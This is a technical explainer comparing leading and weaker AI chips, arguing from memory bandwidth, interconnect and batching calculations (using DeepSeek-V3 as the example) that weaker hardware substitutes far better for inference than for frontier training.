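# Why weaker hardware substitutes better for AI inference than for frontier training

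## Training, inference and what makes a chip weaker

AI accelerators are chips specialised for neural network arithmetic. Developers of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, use them for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the trained model to produce output. Both run best on the newest accelerators, which are expensive and in short supply. If that supply were capped, which work could move to other hardware, and how much of that hardware would it take?

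A leading-edge accelerator, or leading chip, is a current top data-centre AI chip. Weaker hardware means everything below that level: older data-centre chips, chips that vendors cut down to satisfy export rules, Chinese domestic chips and consumer graphics cards. A cap is an agreed or imposed limit on how many leading chips manufacturers make or supply. No worldwide cap is in force. The closest thing is the American export controls, which limit what a single country can buy. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites estimates that about a million chips from NVIDIA, the dominant American designer, reached China legally in 2024. Most were versions that NVIDIA had deliberately weakened to stay under the export-control thresholds.

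The substitution ratio is the number of weaker chips that do the work of one leading chip on a given workload. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. Each has about a third of the performance of a Blackwell, NVIDIA's leading generation at the time, so the ratio on paper is about three. Huawei compensates by installing five times as many chips as NVIDIA puts in a rack. The ratio depends on the workload, because a chip can be poor at one kind of work and good at another.

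### Four properties, five chips

Arithmetic speed is how many operations on decimal numbers a chip can do per second. One operation is a FLOP, and a trillion are a TFLOP. Chips go faster when they store each number in fewer bits, so a speed is hard to interpret without its format, such as FP16 (16 bits) or FP8 (8 bits). Memory capacity, in gigabytes, determines how much of a model fits on the chip. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip reads that memory. Interconnect is the set of links between chips. Its bandwidth is how much data crosses per second, and its latency is the delay before the data arrives.

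The table compares one chip of each type. The figures for Rubin, the leading chip, and the A100, from 2020, come from NVIDIA, with the A100's taken from its datasheet. The figures for the H20, which NVIDIA designed for China, come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. The Ascend 910C figures come from Blablová and Rahman, except the one for its links, which comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. The consumer card is the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, and its figures are NVIDIA's published specifications, rounded.

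| Chip | Type | Arithmetic, FP16 (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links, both directions added (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | Leading | 4,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 3.0 |
| NVIDIA A100 | Older data-centre | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| NVIDIA H20 | Export-grade | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Chinese domestic | 752 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | Consumer | 330 | 24 | 1.0 | 0.06 |

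Dividing the Rubin row by each other row gives a rough ratio for each property. It takes 27 H20s to match one Rubin in arithmetic but only about five to match its memory bandwidth. The A100 trails because it is old, and Rubin has about 13 times its arithmetic speed, nine times its memory bandwidth and five times its link speed. Rubin leads the Ascend 910C by a factor of five or six in both arithmetic and memory bandwidth, and by less in links and capacity. The RTX 4090 is slightly faster than the A100 at arithmetic, but its links are nearly fifty times slower than Rubin's because it has only the standard connector to the rest of the computer.

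The H100, NVIDIA's flagship of 2022, has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic speed. But SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* reports that one of NVIDIA's chips for China, the H20 judging by the headline, is over 20% faster than the H100 in language-model inference. That is about the H20's lead in memory bandwidth (4.0 against 3.3 TB/s). The substitution ratio between the two chips would therefore be near seven when arithmetic speed limits the work and below one when memory bandwidth does.

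These figures are published specifications, which can change. TechRadar reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that NVIDIA cut Rubin's published memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s in September 2026, and its link bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, so older comparisons overstate its bandwidth. The comparison also depends on the number format. Rubin is more than four times faster at FP8 than at FP16, while the H20 is only twice as fast at 8 bits, so the ratio of Rubin's arithmetic speed to the H20's rises from 27 to 59.

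Epoch AI converts chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their arithmetic speed, and warns that this leaves out memory, links between chips, the type of workload and software. Software alone can make a chip perform worse than its arithmetic speed suggests. Huawei's programming tools are younger and less reliable than NVIDIA's. Its 910C chip has 76% of the H100's arithmetic speed on paper, but Blablová and Rahman report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, got about 60% of the H100's performance from it in its own tests.

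A buyer may not mind using seven cheap chips in place of one expensive chip, so performance per dollar also matters. Epoch AI compared NVIDIA's B300, a late Blackwell chip priced at roughly $40,000, with Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT, which it assumed costs $20,000. The B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two may be equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI's estimate of the two companies' total output in 2026 also gives NVIDIA a larger lead in arithmetic, at nearly 200 times Huawei's total, than in memory bandwidth, at 71 times. That estimate counts only the Huawei chips that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory can support.

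### The stages of the work

Pretraining is the large first stage of training. The model reads trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next one. The training software measures the error and works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which is the change to each parameter that would have reduced the error. It adjusts the parameters by a small step of that change and moves to the next batch. A common rule of thumb estimates the total arithmetic as 6 × parameters × tokens. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses this rule to get 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. One Rubin chip at full FP16 speed would take fifty years to do that much arithmetic. Epoch AI says that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its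 time, takes tens of thousands of chips.

Post-training shapes the pretrained model into something people can use. In fine-tuning, the developer continues the pretraining procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, called rollouts, a scoring program or another model grades them, and the training software adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Generating rollouts is ordinary inference, so a good part of what developers count as training has the same hardware needs as inference.

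Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt in one pass of large matrix multiplications, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token, so memory bandwidth is the limit. Huawei has built its product line around this difference. Xu's (2025) keynote for the company, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, presented two chips with the same processor and different memory. The Ascend 950PR has cheap memory and is for prefill. The Ascend 950DT is for decode and training, and has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 2.5 times Epoch AI's figure for the 950PR.

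### Splitting a model across chips

The weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 GB at FP16, before any working data. One Rubin can hold them, but it takes two A100s, H20s or Ascend 910Cs, or six RTX 4090s. Frontier models are much larger, so developers split the work across chips in three main ways.

Data parallelism splits the training examples among replicas, which are complete copies of the model that each run on one or more chips. Each replica computes a gradient from its share of the examples. The replicas then average their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps them identical. Once per step, they exchange an amount of data about as large as the model itself.

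Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers, the successive stages of calculation inside it. One chip computes the first group of layers and sends its intermediate results to the next chip, as on an assembly line. Those results are small compared with the model, so the links between chips carry little data. Keeping every chip busy is difficult because chips late in the line must wait for work to reach them.

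Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips. Each chip holds a slice of the layer's matrices and computes part of the result, and the chips must combine the parts before the next layer can start. They therefore exchange data at every layer, for every training step or output token, and delay hurts performance as much as low bandwidth does. Mixture-of-experts models use only a small part of their parameters, a few "experts", for each token, so a developer can put different experts on different chips and send each token to the chips that hold its experts. Large systems usually combine these methods and keep the heaviest traffic on the fastest links.

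### How fast the links are

In a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI, each chip can send 900 GB/s to the others but only 100 GB/s to the data-centre network outside the rack. For Rubin, NVIDIA's figures come to 1.5 TB/s inside the rack and 225 GB/s outside it, counted in one direction. (NVIDIA and the table above count both directions, which doubles every figure.) Huawei's fast links connect more chips. They join 384 chips in 16 racks at 400 GB/s each, and Huawei has a design for 8,192 chips at 1 TB/s each. Epoch AI cautions that 1 TB/s is the rate at which a chip can send data into a shared network, and that traffic between distant chips may get much less.

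A good home internet connection carries one gigabit per second, or 0.125 GB/s, and many carry a tenth of that. Moving the 140 GB of Llama 3 70B takes 0.16 seconds inside the Blackwell rack, 1.4 seconds over the data-centre network and 19 minutes over the good home connection. Xu promised a latency of 2.1 microseconds between cabinets in Huawei's design, whereas a message between two homes typically takes tens of milliseconds, some ten thousand times longer.

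### The common claim

The usual view is that weaker hardware can replace stronger hardware well for inference but poorly for frontier training. Chinese companies have acted on this view. Blablová and Rahman describe many teams that run their models on Huawei chips and save their scarce NVIDIA chips for large training runs.

People who hold this view mostly give two reasons. The first is that users' requests don't depend on one another, so a developer can put a complete replica of the model on each small group of weaker chips and serve more users by adding groups, with hardly any traffic between them. The second is that training must stay synchronised. All the chips are improving a single set of parameters, so the replicas have to pool their results before going on, and a slow link or chip delays the rest. Low-communication training is an attempt to loosen that constraint by letting replicas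 train alone for many steps and exchange compressed updates only rarely.

Training and inference overlap in their hardware needs. Xu gave decode, one of the two phases of inference, the same chip as training because both need high memory bandwidth and fast interconnect. The synchronisation argument is mainly about links between chips, so its strength depends on which weaker chip a buyer has. It applies most strongly to the RTX 4090. The H20 has the same 900 GB/s link bandwidth as the H100, but training on it takes many more chips to supply the same computing power.

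## What running a model demands of chips and links

DeepSeek-V3 is convenient for working out what inference needs because its developer published both the model and a detailed account of how it runs. DeepSeek's (2024) technical report describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It has 61 layers, and each token passes between them as a list of 7,168 numbers, a length called the hidden size. In every layer after the third, the model picks 8 of 256 experts for each token and adds one more that all tokens use. DeepSeek runs it on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that NVIDIA made to comply with export rules. Today's frontier models may well be larger, which would raise the totals but not change the method of counting.

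### One user on one chip

To produce one token, a chip multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, or about 74 billion. It also has to fetch the parameters from its main memory, because the fast storage beside its arithmetic units holds only tens of megabytes. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, it fetches 37 GB.

An H100 can do 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 3.3 TB per second from memory. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.04 milliseconds (ms) and the reading takes 11 ms, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. A real system needs at least nine H100s to hold the model, because each has only 80 GB of memory, but they would share both jobs and the ratio would stay the same. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study of theoretical limits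 from NVIDIA's research group, similarly found that decode uses 1% or less of the chips' capacity for matrix arithmetic when few users share them.

The same calculation for an H20 gives 0.25 ms of arithmetic and 9 ms of reading from memory, so it would finish the token sooner than the H100 despite its slower arithmetic. With enough memory to hold the model, Rubin would take about 2 ms and the RTX 4090 about 37 ms, nearly all of it for reading.

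### Many users at once

A provider with plenty of customers would not leave a chip idle like this. It would group their requests into a batch, so that the chip reads a parameter once and applies it to one token for every user before reading the next. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, wrote down the result for a dense model, which is one that uses all its parameters for every token:

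time per token = the larger of (bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × users ÷ arithmetic speed)

Only the arithmetic term grows with the number of users. The two terms are equal at a critical batch size, which is bytes per parameter × arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth). On an H100 that is about 300 users. Extra users don't slow generation until the batch reaches that size, after which each one slows everyone down without reducing the cost per token.

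The substitution ratio depends on how many users share a chip, because the critical batch size differs between chips. At FP16 it is 37 users for the H20 and about 210 for Rubin. With 37 users or fewer, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and one Rubin does the work of about five H20s. With more than 210, arithmetic limits both, and one Rubin does the work of 27 H20s. Between those points the ratio rises steadily, reaching 13 at 100 users.

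DeepSeek-V3 complicates this because different users' tokens go to different experts, so a bigger batch requires reading more parameters. About 654 billion of its 671 billion parameters belong to these experts. Erdil estimates the amount of reading with a formula that treats each token's choice of experts as random. The table applies that formula to a hypothetical H100 with enough memory for the whole model, and counts only reading the parameters and doing arithmetic on them.

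| Users in the batch | Read per step (GB) | Time per step (ms) | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 11 | 89 | 89 |
| 32 | 434 | 132 | 8 | 240 |
| 256 | 671 | 203 | 5 | 1,260 |
| 5,500 | 671 | 203 | 5 | 27,000 |

At 256 users, the chip reads practically the whole model at every step, and each user's speed has fallen from 89 tokens per second to five. More users can then join without slowing anyone until there are about 5,500, when arithmetic becomes the limit. A real system spreads the reading over many chips, so everyone gets answers faster. On an H20, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 670 users. Both limits are 18 times what they would be for a dense model, so mixture-of-experts models widen the range in which a chip with good memory and little arithmetic capacity does well.

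DeepSeek's own system falls within that range. It runs decode on units of 320 H800s, with one expert on each chip. An expert usually handles no more than 256 tokens at a time, and DeepSeek reports that memory access is the bottleneck.

### The cost of remembering the conversation

Batches can't grow indefinitely, because each user's conversation takes up memory. For every token so far, the model stores some intermediate results from each layer in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a hardware paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports that this cache takes 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, against 516 KB for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. Even at 70 KB, 5,500 users with 4,000 tokens each would fill 1.5 TB, more than twice the size of the model.

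The chip also has to read a user's whole cache for every new token. Batching doesn't reduce this reading, because each user has a different conversation. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters and a cache of about 360 KB per token. After 100,000 tokens of conversation, the chip must read 36 GB of cache for each new token, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's active parameters. On an H100 rented at $2 per hour, that reading alone costs $6 per million tokens.

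DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache, which saves memory but requires extra arithmetic. Erdil estimates that models of this design often become limited by arithmetic in conversations as short as 10,000 tokens. At that length, by Erdil's formula, each new token needs about 160 billion operations to use the cache, on top of the 74 billion for the parameters. On an H20 at FP16, those extra operations take about 1.1 ms, while reading the 0.7 GB cache takes 0.2 ms. Decode speed usually depends on memory, but it can be limited by arithmetic when a model with a compressed cache handles long conversations in large batches, which puts the H20 at a disadvantage.

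### Reading the prompt

Prefill can reach the arithmetic limit with one user's long document, or with a few shorter prompts that the provider combines. A prompt of 5,500 tokens uses the chip as fully as a batch of 5,500 users would, because the chip reads the model once and applies it to every token. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares prefill to training because both process many tokens in parallel.

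Erdil estimates that an efficient setup running Llama 3 70B uses about 17% of the H100's arithmetic speed in decode, and expects it to use 50% or more in prefill. If so, a provider should be able to sell input tokens at a third of the price of output tokens, which is about the ratio OpenAI charged for GPT-4o.

Weaker chips are much slower at processing prompts. Processing a 10,000-token prompt with DeepSeek-V3 takes at least 740 trillion operations. At full 8-bit speed, that is 0.04 seconds on Rubin and 2.5 seconds on an H20, a far wider gap than when decoding a small batch. A provider with both kinds of chip would do best to process prompts on the leading chips and generate answers on the H20s.

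### Splitting the model by layers

No single consumer card has enough memory to hold a model like this. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits shrinks DeepSeek-V3 to 336 GB, with some loss of accuracy, but that would exactly fill 14 cards of 24 GB and leave no room for the KV cache. Putting four whole layers on each card is more practical. Four layers take about 23 GB, so the model needs 16 cards. The gigabyte or so left on each card can hold the cache for roughly 200,000 tokens of conversation, shared among all users.

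Now suppose the cards belong to ten households with two each, and each household is assigned six or seven consecutive layers, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. For each new token, a household runs its layers and passes the result to the next household. The result is 7,168 numbers of two bytes each, about 14 KB, and takes about 1 ms to send on a 100 Mbps connection. The last household chooses the token and sends it back to the first, which starts the next round.

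The delay between households slows the chain far more than the time spent sending data. If each message takes 20 ms to arrive, the ten messages in a round take 200 ms, which limits one user to five tokens per second. Sending the data adds about 10 ms, and the cards take another 19 ms to read a total of 18.5 GB of active parameters at the RTX 4090's 1 TB/s. The user gets a little over four tokens per second.

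The same arrangement loses almost no speed inside one building. A message over an ordinary office network takes perhaps 0.1 ms, so ten messages add 1 ms to the 19 ms of reading. The user gets about 51 tokens per second, compared with 54 if the network were instantaneous.

While a result is in transit, a household can work for other users. Long delays therefore slow each conversation but don't reduce the chain's total output, as long as there are enough users to fill the gaps and enough memory for their caches. Bandwidth limits the total, since a 100 Mbps line can carry the results for only about 870 tokens per second. Prompts reach that limit quickly. A 4,000-token prompt sends 57 MB across every boundary, which takes 4.6 seconds each time, and the user sees no output until the prompt has passed through the whole chain.

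A provider can also get more than one token out of each round. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. DeepSeek-V3 has a built-in extra layer that guesses one token ahead. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90% of its guesses are correct and that output runs 1.8 times as fast. If the same gain held for the ten households, they would produce about eight tokens per second.

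### Splitting inside the layers

Pipeline parallelism lets a group of chips hold a model too large for any one of them, but it doesn't speed up a single user's answer. The chips work in turn, so each token still requires all the weights to be read in sequence. To speed up a single answer, the chips have to work on the same layer at the same time. Ten chips that each read a tenth of a layer's weights finish reading in a tenth of the time, but they have to exchange data at every layer.

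On the households' 20 ms connections, one exchange in each of 61 layers takes at least 1.2 seconds per token. Spreading the experts over different chips requires two exchanges per layer, one to send tokens to their experts and one to collect the results. Tensor parallelism, which splits every matrix across chips, needs four per layer in Erdil's model, or nearly five seconds per token.

Bandwidth also limits speed, even between data-centre chips. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could run if each chip held one expert and handled 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 numbers, which take up one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. That comes to 6 MB per chip per layer, which takes 0.12 ms to send over a 400 Gbps (50 GB/s) network connection. They count this time twice per layer, because the system alternates between two half-batches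 so that one can compute while the other communicates. Over 61 layers the total is 14.8 ms, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second.

Zhao and colleagues then repeated the calculation for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, whose links carry 900 GB/s, and got an upper limit of about 1,200 tokens per second. They say they have not tested this figure. Both this figure and the earlier one leave out most of the computing time, and they differ only because of the links. On a one-gigabit home connection, the same formula gives nearly six seconds per token, before counting any network delay.

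The delays inside a data centre are far shorter than 20 ms, but they still matter for the fastest services. Davies and colleagues modelled groups of up to 128 chips and found that each exchange has to finish in about a microsecond, a thousandth of a millisecond, or the chips can't make full use of fast memory. When they varied the delay from 0.2 to 10 microseconds for Llama 3.1 405B, with memory like Blackwell's, 128 chips with slow exchanges still beat eight chips with very fast exchanges. The benefit of shorter delays grew as memory got faster. Chips with slow memory therefore lose less performance on an ordinary data-centre network than leading chips do, because they spend more of their time reading from memory.

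### Speed against cost

Adding chips to a single answer shortens the reading and lengthens the exchanges, so there is a best number of chips. Erdil's simplest version of the trade-off, for a group that splits every layer, is

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × 2 × delay × (√chips − 1) + reading time ÷ chips

The square root appears because each exchange involves only one row or column of a grid of chips. With a delay of 1 microsecond and four exchanges per layer, one user of DeepSeek-V3 would wait about 11 ms per token on one imaginary H100, 2.1 ms on 13 and 4.5 ms on 100. Past 13 chips, the extra exchanges add more time than the extra memory saves. With a delay of 20 ms, the formula gives a best group size of one. Splitting each layer between two households would add four seconds per token and save 6 ms of reading from memory.

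At the best group size, the time per token grows with the cube root of the time it takes to read from memory. Chips with an eighth of the memory bandwidth, on equally fast links, can therefore still reach half the top speed, but this takes four times as many chips.

The full model adds conversation length, limited bandwidth, expert splitting and more realistic delays. It takes a model and a chip and finds the cheapest setup for each speed. Erdil used it to compare three generations of NVIDIA data-centre chips on Llama 3 70B at 8 bits:

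| Chip | Top speed (tokens per second, one user) | Chips in the group | Assumed rent per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 152 | 24 | $2.10 |
| A100 | 132 | 32 | $1.50 |
| V100 | 105 | 102 | $0.42 |

The V100 is two generations older than the H100, yet a group of V100s reaches about 70% of the H100's top speed. At these rents, the V100 group costs $43 per hour and the H100 group $50. This comparison is too favourable to weaker hardware for judging a cap, because all three chips have fast data-centre links, which consumer cards lack, and because the rents come from a market in which buyers could get H100s. A cap would push up the price of the older chips.

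Erdil's model gives DeepSeek-V3 a top speed of 215 tokens per second on 14 H100s, at 8 bits and with speculative decoding. The setup that Erdil finds efficient for a commercial provider is slower. It uses 54 chips to serve a batch of 247 users, each of whom gets 116 tokens per second, at a cost of $1.10 per million tokens. Davies and colleagues show how far a provider could trade speed per user for total output. With short conversations, they calculate that 128 Blackwell-class chips could give a lone user 661 tokens per second, or produce 1.5 million tokens per second in total if users accept 17 each. Both studies are calculations, and real software falls short of them, though a simple version of Erdil's model came within a factor of two of the speeds that commercial providers achieved with Llama 3.

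### Memory and links as the bottleneck

Ma and Patterson, both at Google, argue that vendors build AI chips with the wrong balance for decode. Vendors have designed their processors with training in mind and sold scaled-down versions for inference, and none of the mainstream ones was built solely for running language models. Arithmetic speed has also grown much faster than memory bandwidth. Between 2012 and 2022, NVIDIA's chips became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic but only 17 times faster at reading memory. High-bandwidth memory, the kind that vendors stack beside the processor, became about 35% more expensive per gigabyte from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary server memory got cheaper. (The price of every kind of memory then jumped in 2026.)

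They also argue that existing links are poorly suited to inference. Inference used to run on one chip and only training needed a supercomputer, so engineers designed the networks for high bandwidth. Large language models no longer fit on one chip, and decode sends many small messages, so low latency matters more than high bandwidth. Mixture-of-experts models make this worse because they need more memory and more traffic. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, fill the KV cache and keep the user waiting.

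Their article proposes research and reports no new experiments, and Erdil's results qualify it. Erdil finds that in short conversations, doubling memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by at most 20%, so link delay is the bigger obstacle. That finding applies to providers who already use many chips to answer as fast as possible. When providers serve models slowly and cheaply, memory reads and arithmetic take up nearly all the time. In long conversations, Erdil also finds that memory is the main obstacle for most models.

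If arithmetic speed is mostly surplus in decode, the export-grade H20 loses little there, because arithmetic speed is what NVIDIA cut. The RTX 4090, however, trails Rubin by more in memory bandwidth and links than in arithmetic. It is therefore a worse substitute in decode than its arithmetic speed suggests, and worse still if a single layer has to be split across several cards.

### Separate copies and slower answers

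These exchanges all stay within one replica. Erdil points out that inference has no backward pass and no parameter update, so replicas have nothing to share once the provider has sent a request to one of them. Only the text of the prompt and the answer travels between the user and the replica, a few kilobytes for a thousand tokens. If one group of 16 cards can serve DeepSeek-V3, ten groups in ten cities can serve ten times as many users, and a slow or broken group delays only its own users.

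The KV cache is the main thing that is hard to move over slow connections. A provider that runs prefill and decode on separate machines has to send the cache from one to the other, and for a 4,000-token prompt the cache is 280 MB. A 400 Gbps data-centre connection moves that in 6 ms, while a 100 Mbps home connection takes 22 seconds. A user's follow-up message should also go back to the same group of machines, or the new group must process the whole conversation again. These are reasons to keep each group's machines close together, but they don't limit the number of groups.

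Whether the answers are fast enough depends on the use. Four or five tokens per second is about as fast as most people read. Zhao and colleagues mention a server costing about $10,000, with a single consumer graphics card, that runs the full DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20. Ma and Patterson note that batch jobs, such as processing a pile of documents overnight, don't need quick responses. Slow hardware is a bigger problem for reasoning models. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of thought before it answers, the ten households would take more than half an hour to produce them, while Erdil's efficient H100 setup would take about a minute and a half.

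Paying customers seem to care a good deal about speed. To make his model match the prices and speeds that providers offered, Erdil had to assume that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a token delivered twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. The estimate rests on a simple theory of how customers choose and describes a market where fast chips were available. Inference can still move to weaker hardware if users accept slower answers, and the provider can run more replicas to make up the lost volume.

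## What a large training run demands of chips and links

DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 54 days. DeepSeek reports that for most of the run, each batch held 15,360 passages of about 4,000 tokens, or 63 million tokens, and the chips updated the parameters after every batch. At that batch size, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 235,000 updates, or one every 20 seconds.

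Zhao and colleagues put the arithmetic at 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the run. Each chip therefore averaged about 390 TFLOP/s, 39% of the H800's top speed at FP16. Memory speed rarely limits this kind of work, because each chip multiplies very large blocks of numbers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that an H100 spends longer on arithmetic than on reading from memory once every dimension of a multiplication exceeds about 900 numbers. They estimate that training Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, used multiplications of 12,288 by 6,144 by 2,048.

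If other chips could also reach 39% of their top speed, the same run would take about 500 Rubins, 6,100 RTX 4090s or 13,700 H20s. Many buyers could get 6,100 gaming cards, but connecting them is harder.

### Passing results between layers

When ten households run the model as a chain, 14 KB crosses each boundary between them for every token. Training also sends a gradient of the same size back. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 4 × 10¹⁷ bytes at each boundary. A 100 Mbps line would need about 1,100 years to carry it, or half that if it ran at full speed in both directions at once.

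Delay matters much less in training than in inference. The training text already exists, so the chain can process thousands of tokens together, and 20 seconds per update leaves room for many 20 ms messages. The remaining problem is bandwidth, which more lines would supply. About 7,200 chains working in parallel could carry the traffic in 54 days. However, each chain would be a replica, and training replicas have to stay identical.

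### Merging the replicas

The replicas must average their gradients before they can start the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the calculation for DeepSeek-V3 at a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbps:

time per update = 2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days

The factor of two covers sending the gradient and receiving the average. Over 235,000 updates, merging the gradients alone would take about 5,000 years. Adding replicas doesn't help, because each one still has to exchange a gradient as large as the whole model, however few examples it processes. Epoch AI also calculates that, at this speed, the largest model whose replicas could merge their gradients in ten minutes has 600 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

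The same formula gives 107 seconds per update over one 50 GB/s data-centre link, or 290 days in total, more than five times as long as the real run. DeepSeek avoided this by spreading each replica over 1,024 chips, with the layers split into 16 groups and each group's experts divided among 64 chips. Each chip then exchanges only the gradients for its own slice of the model, which takes about 0.1 seconds out of every 20, or seven hours over the whole run.

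Households could slice the model in the same way. How far that gets them depends on how many households a replica needs, and training needs far more memory than inference. (Low-communication training attacks the same problem from another side, by merging less often.)

### What each chip has to hold

A chip running a model stores the weights and the users' caches, while a chip training it stores the weights, the gradient for each weight, and two running averages per weight. One average is of recent gradients and the other is of their squares, and the optimizer uses both to set the size of each step. DeepSeek keeps the weights and gradients at four bytes each and the averages at two bytes each, for a total of 12 bytes per parameter. Keeping the averages at four bytes as well takes 16. Training chips must also hold the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used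 them. DeepSeek stores some of these at one byte each and recomputes others.

Training one replica of DeepSeek-V3 at 12 to 16 bytes per parameter takes 8 to 11 TB of memory, not counting intermediate results. That fills 28 to 38 Rubins, 84 to 112 H20s, or 336 to 448 RTX 4090s. Running the model at 4 bits per parameter takes about 14 RTX 4090s.

A replica needs at least 168 households with two cards each. The model has only 61 layers, so about three households must share each layer, which brings back the slow exchanges inside layers. Every household would merge its 16 GB of gradients with those of its counterparts in the other replicas. Sending and receiving them takes about 70 minutes per update at 60 Mbps, which adds up to 32 years over the run. Spreading each replica over more households would shorten the merge but increase traffic inside the replica.

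Training also needs more precise numbers than inference. Inference can round weights to 8 or even 4 bits because they no longer change. In training, each update changes a weight by a very small fraction, which an 8-bit number would often round away. DeepSeek therefore keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and converts it to FP8, an 8-bit format, for the large multiplications.

Training in FP8 took special work because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up FP8 products. DeepSeek measured errors of nearly 2% on two random matrices with an inner dimension of 4,096. It fixed this by moving the partial sums to more precise units on the chip after every 128 products. FP8 training then stayed within 0.25% of the loss (the prediction error) that 16-bit training reached, in tests on two smaller models each trained on about a trillion tokens. Zhao and colleagues say that no open large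 model had used FP8 for training before.

Blackwell has built-in support for the finer scaling that DeepSeek had to program by hand. The A100 has no FP8 mode. It can multiply 8-bit integers, which suits many inference jobs, but it has to train at 16 bits. An H100 training in FP8 is therefore about six times as fast as an A100 training in FP16, compared with about three times when both use FP16.

### Sending tokens to their experts

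Expert traffic was the largest load on DeepSeek's network. Each layer's 256 experts were spread across 64 chips in eight machines, and each token needed eight experts. The H800's links inside a machine carry 400 GB/s counting both directions, down from 900 GB/s on the H100. Each chip has 50 GB/s between machines. Zhao and colleagues say the slower links inside machines led DeepSeek to avoid tensor parallelism in training.

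DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. For each token, the model first picks at most four machines by adding up the scores of the best experts on each, then chooses experts only from those machines. One copy of the token crosses the slow network to each machine, and faster internal links carry it to the chips that hold the chosen experts.

Even so, each of the 58 layers with experts sends up to four copies of a token's 7,168 numbers between machines, using one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. The backward pass repeats the exchange. Across all 58 layers, the total is 10 MB per token, about 350 times what crosses a single boundary in the chain. If the 2,048 chips shared the load evenly at 50 GB/s each, sending the data for all tokens would take 17 of the 54 days.

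DeepSeek reports that communication would have taken about as long as arithmetic if the two had alternated. Its engineers overlapped them, as they do in inference, which hides almost all of the delay. However, 20 of the H800's 132 processing units then handle messages instead of arithmetic. A chip with weaker links can therefore train a large model if its owner gives up some computing power and some freedom in designing the model.

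### How many chips can share an update

A developer with weaker chips could try to compensate by using more of them. This has limited benefit because training improves the model one update at a time, and each update can use only a limited number of examples.

The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the best direction, and more examples make it less noisy. Once the estimate is good enough, further examples add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier work by McCandlish and colleagues (2018):

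progress per update = largest possible progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

With a batch equal to the noise scale, an update makes half the largest possible progress. Doubling the batch raises that to two-thirds, so twice as many chips bring a third more progress. At ten times the noise scale, an update makes 91% of the largest possible progress. Researchers call the point where returns start to diminish the critical batch size, a term that means something different in inference. In training, it grows as the model improves, which may be why DeepSeek started with 3,072 passages per batch and worked up to 15,360.

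It is uncertain how fast the largest useful batch grows for larger models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it rises with the sixth root of training compute, but cite a measurement by DeepSeek that implies the cube root. Under the usual rule for balancing model size and data, a run with 100 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3 should have about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. If the sixth root is right, its batch could be only 2.2 times as large, so it would need 4.6 times as many updates. To finish in the same 54 days, the run would have to complete each update in about four seconds instead of 20, with ten times as much gradient data to merge. If the cube root is right, it would have nine seconds per update.

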